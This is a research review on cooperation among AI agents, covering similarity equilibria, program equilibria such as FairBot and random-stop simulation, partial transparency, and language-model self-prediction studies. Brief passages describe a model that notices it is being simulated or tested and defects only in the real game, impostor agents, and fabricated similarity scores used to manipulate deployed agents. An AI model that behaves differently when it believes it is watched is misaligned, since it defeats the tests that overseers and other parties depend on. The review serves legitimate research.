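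The thresholds depend on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Kundu and colleagues mostly use, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, both thresholds are 1/2, so the range of partial cooperation disappears. If each agent instead gets 10 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 11, the threshold falls to 1/10.

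The number *b* also differs from the probability of a match, which had to exceed 5/7 for an evidential decision theorist to cooperate with these payoffs. A mismatch meant that the other player did the opposite of whatever the agent chose, whereas with *b*, a player who doesn't follow keeps to the original strategy. If "70% similar" means a 70% chance of a match, the agent should defect, because 0.70 is below 5/7, but mutual cooperation is the equilibrium if it means that *b* is 0.70.

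Kundu and colleagues use the similarity equilibrium mainly to describe how language models reason, and leave open whether an ideal agent should reason this way. A causal decision theorist would still defect at any value of *b*.

Some games have no similarity equilibrium when *b* is between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, three options beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A winner gets 2, a loser gets −2, and players who match get 1 each. If both choose rock, switching to paper is worth 2 − *b*, which is more than 1 for any *b* below 1. Mixing the options fails too, because a player does better by committing to one of them, which makes a match more likely. The players can settle on one of the three options only if they are certain that they are exact copies.

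### Larger groups

With more than two players, Kundu and colleagues assume that each of the others follows a switch independently. If *n* players are equally similar, all the others follow with probability *b* to the power *n* − 1. In that case the player gets what everyone would get from the new strategy. In every other case its payoff falls short of that by at most *R*, the difference between its highest and lowest payoffs in the game. A similarity equilibrium therefore satisfies:

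equilibrium payoff ≥ best payoff from a shared strategy − *R*(1 − *b*^(*n* − 1))

For two players with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *R* is 5. At *b* = 0.9, the formula guarantees each player at least 2.5, although each gets 3. The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. The table gives the largest possible loss as a share of *R*.

| Players | *b* = 0.9 | *b* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
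| 3 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 34% | 4% |
| 10 | 61% | 9% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Losses on this scale can occur when success requires everyone. In the earlier example, voting costs each of ten agents $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If nobody is voting, an agent that considers voting expects all nine others to join with probability *b*⁹, so voting is worth the cost only if *b* is above 0.46. With a hundred agents, *b* must be above 0.93. A hundred agents with a similarity of 0.93 can therefore remain in an equilibrium where nobody votes, and each misses out on nearly a million dollars.

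Cooperation in other group problems requires much less similarity. In a *public goods game*, each player may contribute one unit to a common pot, and the group multiplies the pot by a factor *k* and shares it equally. Every extra contributor helps the group, whether or not the others contribute. Kundu and colleagues show that full contribution is the only equilibrium when *b* is above (*n* − *k*)/(*k*(*n* − 1)). If *k* is 1.5, the threshold is 0.5 for three players and 0.63 for ten, and it never exceeds 2/3 for any group size.

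The definition applies only when all players use the same strategy, so it can't describe a mixed group in which only the similar agents contribute. For everyone to contribute in equilibrium, each player's similarities to all the others must add up to at least *n*/*k* − 1. Suppose that ten agents play with *k* = 2, so the sum must be at least 4. Nine of them are exact copies, and the tenth has a similarity of 0 to the rest. Each copy's sum is 8, but the outsider's is 0, so the outsider would rather keep its unit. The nine copies would still benefit from contributing, because each would get 1.8 instead of the 1 it would get if nobody contributed.

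### Agents that infer likeness from behaviour

An agent without a similarity score has to work out for itself how similar it is to the other agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of such agents. A conventional learning agent keeps a list of possible environments and updates their probabilities as it makes observations. An *embedded Bayesian agent* instead keeps a list of possible universes, each describing the agent's own behaviour and everything around it, including other agents. It is therefore uncertain about its own policy and learns about it from its own actions.

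An embedded agent's own action is also evidence about what other agents will do. If the agent cooperates, it can rule out every universe in which it would have defected, including those in which a copy of it also defects, so the other agent seems more likely to cooperate. The agent uses these conditional probabilities to choose its actions, which makes its reasoning a form of evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues chose this approach partly because language models also learn to estimate conditional probabilities.

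One measure of likeness is *mutual information*, which here is how much knowing the agent's own policy reveals about its environment, including the other agents. Suppose only two policies are possible, always cooperating and always defecting, and they are equally likely. If the agent is sure that it faces a copy, its own policy determines the other's, and the mutual information is one bit. If it gives equal chances to a copy and an unrelated agent, the mutual information is 0.19 bits. If it is sure that the other agent is unrelated, the mutual information is zero and the agent acts as a conventional agent would. The measure describes the agent's beliefs, and it is also one bit for an agent that is sure its opponent will do the opposite.

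In one of the paper's examples, two copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They care only about the current round, so fear of later punishment doesn't affect their choices. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts by assigning probability *c* to the other having an identical policy, and the remaining probability to it having an unrelated one. If *c* is no more than 1/2, they begin by defecting. Because copies always act alike and unrelated agents match only by chance, each matching round makes the copy hypothesis more likely. Once its probability passes 1/2, which is also the similarity threshold for these payoffs, both agents switch to cooperation and keep cooperating.

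They may never reach that point, because an unrelated agent that always defects looks just like a copy for as long as both are defecting. Let *m* be the prior probability that an unrelated agent would defect forever against a defector. Even identical copies end up cooperating only if *c* is above *m*/(1 + *m*), and otherwise they defect forever. If *m* is 5%, *c* must start above 4.8%, and if *m* is 20%, above 16.7%.

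Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high *c* on grounds of simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a rule that favours simple hypotheses will give it more weight. This is a reasonable starting point for an agent that knows nothing else, but knowing how common its own model is among the agents it meets would give it better evidence.

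The theory also requires a *grain of truth*: the agent must give nonzero probability to the universe it is actually in. This is hard to arrange when agents predict each other. If the first agent's list of possible universes leaves out the second agent's actual policy, adding it changes the first agent's predictions and perhaps its best policy. That new policy may then be missing from the second agent's list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues construct lists that avoid this regress for idealised agents that consider every computable universe. Nobody has shown that a language model meets the grain-of-truth condition.

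When the condition holds, the agents' predictions approach the truth, and in repeated games their play approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. If the agents start with the same beliefs, their play approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they also agree on what would happen if one of them acted differently. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium, but mutual defection can be one too, because every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some set of shared beliefs about what would happen.

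Subjective embedded equilibrium rules out very little outside simple repeated games. When agents are also unsure what rewards their actions will bring, any combination of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never find out that it is wrong. Predictions about cooperation therefore depend mostly on the agents' initial beliefs.

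Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to current models in a follow-up, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. They found that agents built on foundation models, such as large language models, consistently settled into stable cooperation in simplified social dilemmas when they planned optimally. They say the agents cooperated because each inferred that its partner behaves as it does. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents had complete records to learn from, either of their games with each other or of each agent's games against the same computer-controlled characters. The result is good evidence that such inference can sustain cooperation, but an agent that meets a stranger only once may have no such record.

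### Who measures likeness, and can anyone fake it?

Cooperation in a diff meta game requires a difference score that both owners can trust. Suppose an owner could submit a policy that always defects and still get a difference score of 0. In the threshold example, the other policy would cooperate, and the defecting owner would earn 4 instead of 3. Owners who expected this would stop relying on the score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the score is the same for every pair of policies, the only equilibria are those of the original game.

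They suggest that a mediator could supply the number, or that agents might see that the same code base produced both their policies. Shared code is weaker evidence of similarity for language models because their prompts may differ. A mediator would therefore have to compare their whole policies, including the prompts, on the decision at hand.

In a similarity equilibrium, each player judges *b* for itself, and the definition doesn't require that judgement to be accurate. Kundu and colleagues tried two ways of scoring how similar two language models are. One applies an external formula, usually the share of test questions that both models answer identically, and the other asks each model to rate its similarity to the other. Neither measures *b* directly. Two models may agree on 95% of exam questions because both know the answers, yet one may change its mind about cooperating while the other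 does not. Some models cooperated even when the scores came from coin tosses, and Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate deployed agents.

An embedded agent doesn't have to trust a measurer, but an impostor can act like a copy until it would gain by defecting. In the repeated example the policies are deterministic, so one mismatch proves that the other agent isn't a copy, and the impostor gains for only one round. With random sampling, two real copies of a language model will sometimes act differently. One mismatch is then only weak evidence of an impostor, so an impostor could defect now and then without revealing itself.

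## Can agents that read or simulate each other cooperate without being alike?

An agent that can read or run another agent's code has better evidence of what the other will do than past behaviour gives, so the two may be able to cooperate without being copies. Game theorists study this by imagining two owners who each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives the other's full text before it chooses. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither owner can gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although others had described similar games in the 1980s.

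As with difference scores, an owner who submits a different program may change what the other program does. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who worked on those scores, says these games are a fairly literal model of how people might deploy AI systems. For example, a charity could publish the code that decides where its donations go, and other charities' programs could read it. An owner can also keep the code secret, which leaves the other program with nothing to respond to.

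### Programs that look for their own text

The simplest program of this kind cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both owners submit it, both programs cooperate and each owner gets 3. If one owner submits a different program, the other owner's program defects and the first owner gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. The program only compares the two texts, without predicting what the other program will do or calculating which move has the higher payoff.

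This makes cooperation fragile. In an example from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), the two programs defect against each other if one owner adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips. Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space would have the same effect, as would writing the rule the other way round ("if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate").

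Two owners can avoid the problem by agreeing on a program text beforehand, but strangers who write their programs at different times can't. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use the name CliqueBots for programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. They note that a programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would then have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation.

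Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. Filan took part in a tournament where many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a certain piece of code. In an earlier tournament, as Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained words that other programs looked for and defected anyway.

### Simulation with a random stop

A program can run the other program to see what it does, regardless of how it is written. Suppose two programs, A and B, each run the other with their own text as the input and copy the result. A runs B, which runs A, which runs B, and so on, so neither program ever returns an answer.

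Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends this regress with a random draw. With a small probability *e*, his program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated move. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the program in a few lines of Python.

Suppose that A and B both follow this rule, with *e* = 0.1. A makes its draw and doesn't stop, so it simulates B. The simulated B doesn't stop either, so it simulates A. This inner A does stop, and cooperates. The simulated B copies that move, and the real A copies the simulated B, so both cooperate. The real B runs a separate chain of simulations. Every chain ends with a program that cooperates, and every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

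A chain contains 1/*e* program runs on average, including the original, which is 10 in this example. About one chain in 200 continues past 50 runs. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The simulated games take the place of earlier rounds, so the programs need to play only once.

*e* can't be too large, because the program cooperates with a defector whenever it stops at once. Suppose that one owner submits a program that defects with probability *d*. The random-stop program defects in return only if it runs a simulation and the simulated opponent defects, which has probability (1 − *e*)*d*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the deviating owner's average payoff is:

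3 + (2 − 3(1 − *e*))*d* − (1 − *e*)*d*²

An owner whose program always defects gets 1 + 4*e*, which is no better than 3 if *e* is at most 1/2. Occasional defection is again harder to deter. When *d* is small, the last term hardly matters, and the owner gains if 3(1 − *e*) is less than 2, or equivalently if *e* is above 1/3. At *e* = 0.4, always defecting earns the owner 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns about 3.02. Two random-stop programs are therefore in equilibrium only if *e* is at most 1/3.

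These are the same two thresholds as in the similarity equilibrium, with 1 − *e* in place of the likeness *b*. The random-stop program follows a change of strategy with probability 1 − *e*, whatever the other program is like. Its code specifies the response that similar agents get from being similar, so nobody has to estimate how alike the two programs are.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit on *e* to 2/3. Oesterheld also notes that only one of the two programs needs the random stop, because that is enough to end every chain. The other can be a plain copier.

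With a smaller *e*, a random-stop program loses less to defectors but takes longer to run. Against a program that always defects, its owner averages 1 − *e*, compared with 1 for defecting every time. At *e* = 0.01 this loss is negligible, but the average chain contains 100 runs. If each run were a long piece of reasoning by a large language model, one decision would take about a hundred times as much computation as usual.

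### What simulation can and cannot sustain

With three players, the random stop may fail to end the simulations. Suppose each program stops with probability *e* and otherwise simulates both others, so each simulation can start two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that when *e* is below 1/2, the chance that such a program ever finishes is at most *e*/(1 − *e*). At *e* = 0.1, this bound is about 11%.

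In their solution, each program draws a random number that places it at some round of an imaginary repeated game. A program at round one acts immediately. A program at a later round simulates all the players at every earlier round, then responds to that history. It places the simulated programs at earlier rounds by giving them shortened versions of its own sequence of random numbers, so the simulations must end and a simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and unless the program stores and reuses their results, its average running time is infinite for small *e*, even though every run eventually ends.

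If these programs all read the same random sequence, they can sustain any outcome that the players could reach together and that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. These are almost all the outcomes that programs can sustain by comparing texts, and these programs avoid the fragility of that method. If each program has only its own random numbers, they can sustain fewer outcomes.

Cooper and colleagues show the difference with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects alone, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split of 9 each. One pirate hiring a lawyer isn't enough to stop a defector, so two pirates who want to punish the third must both hire one at the same time.

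With shared randomness, both pirates' programs run the same simulations and detect the same defections. Without it, one program may detect a defection that the other misses. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a pirate defects three-quarters of the time and averages more than 10 however the others respond. They prove that, without shared randomness, programs that run each other but don't read each other's code cannot sustain full cooperation in this game. The proof excludes programs that punish by never finishing. The limit matters mainly when punishment requires coordination. If each player's action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the others do, private randomness is enough to sustain the full range of outcomes above the minimax payoffs.

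Simulation can also lead to cooperation when only one agent does it. Suppose an investor has $3 and can keep it or send it to a trustee, which doubles it to $6. The trustee can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair, returning $4 and keeping $2. If the investor's program simulates the trustee's program once and sends the money if the trustee is fair in that run, a trustee that is greedy a quarter of the time averages $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. Cooper and colleagues have the investor simulate the trustee twice and send the money only if it is fair both times. The same trustee then averages $1.69, and its best policy is always to be fair. The two programs have almost nothing in common, and the trustee's program doesn't read the investor's.

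### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study programs that try to prove what another program will do instead of running it. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because any text can be encoded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

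Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this result is less obvious. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what the two programs would do. After a few minutes of discussion, about 95% wrongly predicted that the proof search would fail and both would defect.

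The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any statement P, and suppose that a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove P itself. Barasz and colleagues apply it to two FairBots with different texts:

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
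2. If B is provable, the first FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so A is true. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. Anyone can establish this from the two programs' texts, so the proof system can prove it too.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

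The argument requires only that each program cooperates when it finds the right proof, so the two can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different axioms. Mutual defection would be just as consistent with the rule "cooperate if and only if the other provably cooperates". The programs cooperate instead because FairBot acts only on a proof of cooperation.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues describe it roughly as "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". If the agents verified the sentence, they could also verify that they will cooperate, which would make them cooperate. The sentence is therefore true. This reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence, so the agents can verify it, and they cooperate.

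A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Critch and colleagues study a FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to *k* characters. They show that two of these FairBots still cooperate if *k* is large enough. Checking every possible string in alphabetical order would take far too long, but a program could start with the proof its author expects to work. If both programs do this, they can finish in a fraction of a second.

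The result also holds when the programs act with some randomness. In one variant, each program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. When *q* is 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

### Programs that still fail to cooperate

Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two identical CUPODs defect against each other if their proof searches are long enough, even though CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator. A proof that both CUPODs will defect would make them both defect, so Löb's theorem implies that they can find such a proof, just as it implies that two FairBots can find a proof that they will both cooperate.

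Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question for a specific proof system. They showed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CUPOD cooperates. FairBot's owner gets 5 and CUPOD's owner gets 0.

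Another program in Critch and colleagues' paper is meant to avoid exploitation by defecting if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against everyone, although Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If the program defects, the statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is automatically true, because its first half is false. The program therefore defects if it can prove that it will defect, and Löb's theorem again guarantees that such a proof exists.

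FairBot cooperates even with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, so its owner gets 3 from such a program when defecting would have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program defects against unconditional defectors before it cooperates.

| Program | Against itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
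|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot (identical text) | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Random stop | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability *e* |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot, unlimited search | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| CUPOD | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

PrudentBot may be harder to build with a limited search. To show that a FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that the FairBot's search for a proof will fail. Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot use stronger axioms for this step. A program with a limit on proof length can only use longer proofs instead, and these may exceed its limit. According to Duclaux and colleagues, whether a limited PrudentBot cooperates with or defects against its own copy depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

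Oesterheld proved that FairBot, PrudentBot, the random-stop program and a fourth program cooperate with each other in every pairing, even though they are built on different principles. The fourth cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's.

To join this group, PrudentBot must relax its requirement that the other program always defect against an unconditional defector. The random-stop program cooperates with such a defector with probability *e*, so an unmodified PrudentBot will defect against it. At *e* = 0.1, PrudentBot must accept a 90% chance of defection instead.

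Being alike is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for these programs to cooperate. A random-stop program and a FairBot have no method in common but always cooperate with each other, while two identical CUPODs never do. Cooperation depends more on what each program does when it finds a proof and when it finds none.

Oesterheld's result is somewhat reassuring for an owner who doesn't know what others will submit, but it covers only four programs, all designed to cooperate. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers usually don't formally define a "robust" program equilibrium. For example, nobody has settled how severely a program should punish another that cooperates 95% of the time.

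### Seeing only part of the other program

In practice, agents are more likely to have some information about each other than to have each other's complete code. An agent might be able to send the other agent test questions, or might know which company built the other agent's model. Duclaux and colleagues model this as *partial transparency*. Each program receives a *belief*, a list of the programs the other might be, with a probability for each. Difference scores are another form of partial transparency.

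Partial information about the other program doesn't help if each owner can always switch to a program that makes any move the owner likes, without changing what the other program learns. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only stable outcomes in which neither owner randomises are then those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent before dealing with it has the same problem if the agent can tell the tests from the real interaction, because it can behave well in the tests and then do as it likes.

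The researchers then measured how much transparency is needed for cooperation. Eight simple programs, including FairBot, CUPOD, several simulators and the two unconditional programs, played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The researchers first assumed full transparency and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 populations began with random mixes of the eight programs and ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

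Adding two hostile programs made little difference, and 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. One of the two cooperates with every program except FairBot, even with unconditional defectors.

Duclaux and colleagues measured partial transparency as the percentage by which a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity falls from its initial level. The scale runs from 0%, where the program learns nothing, to 100%, where it knows exactly which program it faces. They also gave each program a level of *caution*. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates if it sees at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

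Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8, with beliefs based on how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 14%, or 7% when beliefs were based on similarities in the code instead. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

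These thresholds belong to one set of eight programs and one set of payoffs, so we can infer little from them about how much two commercial agents would need to know about each other. Some also depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths, because the researchers assumed that certain proofs don't fit within the programs' limits. If those proofs do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The theorem about hidden switches explains the general pattern, since a program can't punish a defection it can't detect, so the pattern is more believable than the numbers.

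Duclaux and colleagues expect frontier language models to follow the same pattern, but did not test any as players. They did use language models to analyse the programs. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of a proof library of about 159,000 lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The library settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on the unsolved problem. Current models can therefore work out how small programs will act towards each other, even when the programs' reasoning is circular, but this does not show whether a model would cooperate after reading another agent's code.

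### Obstacles for neural networks

An owner can publish a language model's weights, which are a kind of source code, but nobody can tell from reading them what the model will decide, as one can with a ten-line program. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will output. A FairBot that meets such a network will find no proof that the network cooperates, so it will defect, even if the network would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it gives owners a reason to build agents that others can check.

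They also suggest that the results could extend to agents that don't use formal logic. Such an agent would need to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and to reason about those derivations and how much computation they take. This is plausible for capable language models but still a conjecture. FairBot's safety also depends on its proofs being right, and a model's belief that another agent will cooperate can be wrong.

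Simulation is more practical, because a program can run a network without analyzing it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs in these games could be prompts that people write and language models interpret. Two owners whose agents use the same public model could then exchange prompts, and each agent could run the other's prompt on the shared weights. Agents on different models would need access to each other's model, though query access might be enough. Either way, the owners would have to reveal their instructions, which may include the highest price they are willing to pay.

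Simulation also works only if the simulated agent can't tell it is being simulated. The short programs in these proofs receive the same input whether or not they are being simulated. A language model might notice that a conversation looks like a test, or that a tool returns made-up results. If it cooperated in simulations and defected in the real game, the random-stop program would always cooperate with it, and the model's owner would get 5 every time.

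Finally, an agent has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. Critch and colleagues assume this by giving each program a valid copy of the other's code. An owner who can show one program and run another can defect undetected. If both owners can do this, Duclaux and colleagues' theorem applies and only mutual defection is stable.

Proving which weights a language-model agent is running would not be enough, because its prompt and scaffolding could still differ from those shown.

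## Can a language model predict its copies by looking at itself?

An agent that can't read or run another agent's program can still try to predict what it would do in the other's place. This self-prediction helps it deal with a copy only if the prediction matches what the agent would really do and fits a copy's behavior better than a dissimilar agent's.

Three abilities are easy to confuse here:

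- *Running the same computation*: the agent makes its own choice and infers that an exact copy has made the same one.
- *Reporting in advance*: the agent states what it would do in a situation it is not yet in.
- *Recognising its own output*: the agent reads a text and judges whether its own model wrote it.

Copies can make the same choice without any self-knowledge. Two copies of a deterministic chess program choose the same move in the same position, although neither can describe how it plays. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs to know that the other player is an exact copy, but someone can tell it this, as researchers do in some experiments. It doesn't have to predict its own choice or recognise the other player's writing.

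However, this only tells the agent what a copy does with the same input. A buying agent that wants to know how a copy will act as the seller has to run the model on the seller's input, or report in advance what it would do in that role. It can also combine the two by writing out the seller's reasoning step by step until it reaches a decision.

### How random sampling weakens the match

Suppose a model cooperates 80% of the time, at random. Two independent copies will then make the same choice in 68% of games (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

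An agent that predicts its copy's choice by running the decision once will also be right 68% of the time. If it runs the decision three times and predicts the majority choice, it will be right about 74% of the time. If it always predicts the more common choice, it will be right 80% of the time.

| How often the model cooperates | How often two copies match | How often "it will cooperate" is right |
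|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |

Correlation falls even faster. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026), a study of a game in which the minority wins, hypothesizes that the choices of two agents on the same model have a correlation of about (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is how often each agent follows a tendency they share. This is 0.64 when *q* is 90%, 0.36 at 80% and 0.04 at 60%.

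In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this noise adds to a forecaster's errors. They asked models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had other models predict their answers for similar patients. Even an ideal forecaster, which always names the model's most likely answer, would make 22% as many errors with Qwen3-32B as forecasters that saw only the model's answer about the first patient. With Gemma-3-27B, the figure was 9%. Most of the forecasters' errors therefore had other causes, at least for short answers.

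Owners can remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but an agent may not be able to tell its own setting. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models did no better than chance. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models, given the same text, judged a model's temperature at least as well as the model itself did.

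### Different prompts and histories

Different prompts can make copies behave more differently than sampling does. Suppose one owner's instructions lead a model to cooperate 90% of the time, while another owner's lead it to cooperate 20%. Two copies with these prompts choose the same action in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of games, about half as often as two tossed coins match. If the first agent predicts that the second will do what the first usually does, it will be wrong 80% of the time. To predict well, it needs the second agent's prompt, which the other owner may keep secret.

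Conversation history can cause a similar problem. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a model's self-reports are informative about its behaviour when the questions are about that specific behaviour, they are asked in the same session as the behaviour, and the behaviour doesn't depend on context. A copy always runs in another session, so it doesn't meet the second condition. An embedded Bayesian agent would learn about its own policy from its past actions, but a language model has no record of its other conversations unless its scaffolding supplies one.

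### Training a model to predict itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an influential test of whether models can predict their own answers. They showed a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the original prompt separately to check the prediction.

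At first, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model further, or fine-tuned it, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on sets of prompts it had not trained on rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could make this gain just by learning patterns from the examples, so Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

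The forecasts also followed changes in behaviour. After training GPT-4o to predict itself, the researchers trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its answers changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model may predict a property of its answer by simulating the answer internally and then reporting the property. If so, predicting partly involves running the same computation as answering. This would also explain why the models failed with longer outputs. When asked whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, or what they would call the main character of a story, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. An agent's move in a negotiation often follows a long stretch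 of reasoning, so it may be just as hard to predict this way.

The paper raises the possibility that a model with such self-knowledge could coordinate with other instances of itself without communicating. The researchers found no clear improvement when they tested the trained models on coordinating with themselves.

### Self-knowledge or likeness?

Binder and colleagues concluded that models have *privileged access* to themselves, meaning information about their own behaviour that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point to a simpler explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model's guesses may fit its own behaviour best, even without privileged access, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model.

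The researchers tested this on 21 open models, including near-copies of one model that differed only in their random starting weights. They asked each model questions such as which of two sentences is better English, then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and every other model assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of its close relatives, and the match was significantly worse only for unrelated models. Similarity between models explained this pattern, with no detectable additional effect from being the same model.

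This undermines the claim that models introspect, but an agent doesn't need introspection to predict a copy. It is enough that its forecasts get more accurate the more similar the other player is. The larger problem is that a model's answers matched even its own probabilities poorly. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also separate self-prediction from introspection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that a model could predict its own answer by simulating its ordinary processing, without representing anything about its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, not because they are aware of how they process information. Simulation would be enough for a model to predict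 a copy, even without introspection.

Later training experiments give conflicting evidence about whether a model has any advantage in predicting itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Without training, Qwen3-8B got both right 8.9% of the time.

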